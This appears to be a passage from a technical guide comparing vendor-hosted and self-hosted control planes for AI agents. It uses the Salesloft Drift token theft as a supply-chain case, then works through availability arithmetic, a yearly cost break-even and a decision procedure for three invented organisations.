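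### One vendor, hundreds of customers

Vendor-hosted services are also exposed to supply-chain attacks. Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites, connected to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their support cases. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for those connections. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

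From 8 to 18 August, the attackers copied data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed the attackers searching the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, and concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials.

According to a timeline published by Cloudflare (2025), one of hundreds of affected companies, the attacker first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job to hide it. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. Salesloft had revoked the Drift connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't learn of the breach until 23 August.

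The same precautions would have had different effects in the three attacks:

| Precaution | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Prevents installation | Prevents installation | No effect, because customers installed nothing |
| Signature check | Works only if the project signs its packages | Probably fails, because the official pipeline built the release | No effect |
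| Egress allowlist at the customer | Blocks the known destination | Blocks any unlisted destination | No effect, because the data left from Salesforce |
| Credentials that expire within an hour | Limit later use | Expire before the observed tests | Help only if the thief can't renew them |

Drift's customers could still have limited the theft. Cloudflare recommends giving each integration the least access it needs and accepting its credentials only from known network addresses. If Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from Salesloft's servers, a thief elsewhere couldn't have used them.

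Vendor hosting made the breach easier to end. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen tokens for all customers at once, whereas each affected LiteLLM user had to find the malicious package and replace every secret on the machine. The three incidents show that a self-hosting company can delay or inspect a dangerous release if it has the staff, while a vendor's customer has to rely on limiting what the vendor can reach. Three incidents are too few to establish which arrangement attackers breach more often.

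### Adding up the outages

Suppose a refund needs five components: the tool gateway, the decision point, the authorisation server, the policy database and the record store. Each works 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. The chance that all five are working is:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

A year has 8,760 hours, so refunds stop for about 44 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if they needed only one component. Adding a second copy of a component helps because the service stops only when both copies fail:

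| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Five components, no copies | 99.5% | 43.7 hours |
| Five components, two independent copies of each | 99.9995% | 2.6 minutes |
| The same, but a tenth of each component's downtime affects both copies | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |
| Two independent copies of everything except the database | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |

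The estimate of 2.6 minutes of downtime a year is unrealistically low because both copies can fail from the same cause. An expired certificate, a faulty upgrade or a wrong firewall rule can stop both at once. If only a tenth of the downtime is shared, total yearly downtime rises about a hundredfold. Keeping the copies in different buildings and upgrading them on different days reduces the number of shared causes.

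Relying on a single database can cancel most of the benefit of running several copies of a server. Kubiya's sample configuration runs three copies, but they all depend on a database at one address. Airlock currently supports only one copy of its control plane because it keeps its state on a single storage volume.

Replication lets staff upgrade one copy while the other keeps working. It doesn't replace backups, because an accidental deletion reaches the second copy within seconds and a stolen administrator key works on both.

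Repair time can matter more than the number of copies. If a component fails at six on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until eight on Monday morning, the outage lasts 62 hours, which is more than the 44 hours of downtime expected from five unreplicated components in a year.

A vendor's service also has several components in series, so these figures alone don't show that it would be more reliable. The shop should compare its total with the vendor's record for the whole service, including the internet connection between them. It should count only outages that stop work, since gateways with a cached policy can continue some tasks without the control plane.

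### A yearly cost comparison

The prices in this worked example are assumptions, not quotations. An engineer costs €100,000 a year, including taxes and overheads. Both arrangements provide cover at all hours, and each agent handles about as much work as the support agent. Spending on model fees, policy writing and agent testing is the same either way, so the comparison leaves it out.

| Yearly cost | Vendor-hosted | Self-hosted |
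|---|---|---|
| Staff | €10,000, a tenth of an engineer | €150,000, one and a half engineers |
| On-call pay | In the vendor's fee | €30,000 |
| Servers, storage and backups | In the vendor's fee | €24,000 |
| Outside security tests and audit work | In the vendor's fee | €12,000 |
| Basic fee | €10,000 | None |
| Total before counting agents | €20,000 | €216,000 |
| Additional cost for each agent | €2,400 | €400 |

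For *n* agents, the two arrangements cost the same when:

20,000 + 2,400n = 216,000 + 400n

The answer is 98 agents. Below that number the vendor is cheaper, and above it self-hosting is. Machines make up only a ninth of the fixed cost of self-hosting, so free software and cheaper servers change the result much less than staffing does:

| Change in the assumptions | Agents at which costs are equal |
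|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| The vendor halves its price per agent | 245 |
| Self-hosting needs one more engineer | 148 |
| An existing team already provides on-call cover and needs only half an engineer more | 33 |
| The company accepts office-hours cover, with one engineer and no on-call pay | 58 |

The 33-agent case supports one of nate's three exceptions, that self-hosting can suit a company that already has a team running Kubernetes. The other two are systems cut off from the internet and strict rules on where data may go. The office-hours case isn't a like-for-like comparison because the vendor's staff also work at night.

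A large customer can often negotiate a lower price per agent, which raises the break-even point. The table also leaves out the cost of a breach, for which the shop has no reliable estimate under either arrangement.

### A decision procedure

Price should come last, because a legal duty or a lack of staff can rule out the cheaper option.

1. Legal duty: find out whether a law, regulator or customer contract forbids an outside vendor to run the control plane or hold its records. If so, the choice is between self-hosting and a provider that the authority accepts. If the law only sets conditions, write them into the vendor's contract.
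2. Data sensitivity: decide whether the vendor may read what the agent's tools return and hold the credentials for them. If it may not, choose between a hybrid and full self-hosting.
3. Staff: check whether the organisation can install an urgent fix within three days, even during holidays, and answer a serious alert at night. If it can't, it shouldn't self-host. An organisation that has to self-host by law but lacks the staff should hire an outside operator or postpone the agent.
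4. Tolerance for outage: establish how long the agent's work can wait and who can do it by hand. If it can wait only minutes, the organisation needs duplicate systems and staff on call, or a vendor that can demonstrate both.
5. Scale: compare the yearly costs of the options that remain, using real quotations.

Applied to three invented organisations, with the cost assumptions above, the procedure gives different answers:

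| | Public hospital, 15 agents | Bank, 300 agents | Online shop, 50 employees, 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | No general ban, but a local rule may exclude some vendors | DORA permits a vendor, with conditions | Data protection law permits a vendor, with a suitable contract |
| Data | Patients' records | Accounts and payments | Orders, addresses and complaints |
| Staff | IT staff at all hours, with little Kubernetes experience | Platform and security teams at all hours | One administrator |
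| Tolerance for outage | One day, with bookings by telephone | Minutes | One day |
| Vendor-hosted cost | €56,000 | €740,000 | €24,800 |
| Self-hosted cost | €222,000 | €336,000 | €216,800 |
| Choice | Hybrid | Self-hosted | Vendor-hosted |

The hospital's agents book appointments and answer questions about them. A hybrid keeps patients' records and database passwords inside the hospital and costs somewhere between the two totals. The hospital still has to run the gateway, the part that most urgently needs fixes, so it should train at least two people to update it before the first agent starts. If a local rule excluded every suitable vendor, the hospital could pay a specialist company to run the whole system on site, beginning with a single agent.

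The large bank should self-host because, at its scale, it could hire four more engineers and still pay slightly less than the vendor's price. A bank with 20 agents and no platform team should buy from the vendor instead. The large bank should run copies of the software in two data centres and test each release before it reaches production. It also needs a plan for replacing the software if the supplier stops issuing security fixes.

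For the shop, self-hosting would cost almost nine times as much and leave one administrator on call every night of the year. Vendor hosting is the better choice if the shop limits what someone who breaks into the vendor could do. The refund service can stay in the shop's own account, keep the payment key and enforce the €100 limit and the daily cap of €2,000. It should accept the vendor's requests only from the vendor's network addresses. The vendor's credentials should give access only to the order in the current case, and an employee should be able to block those credentials without the vendor's help.
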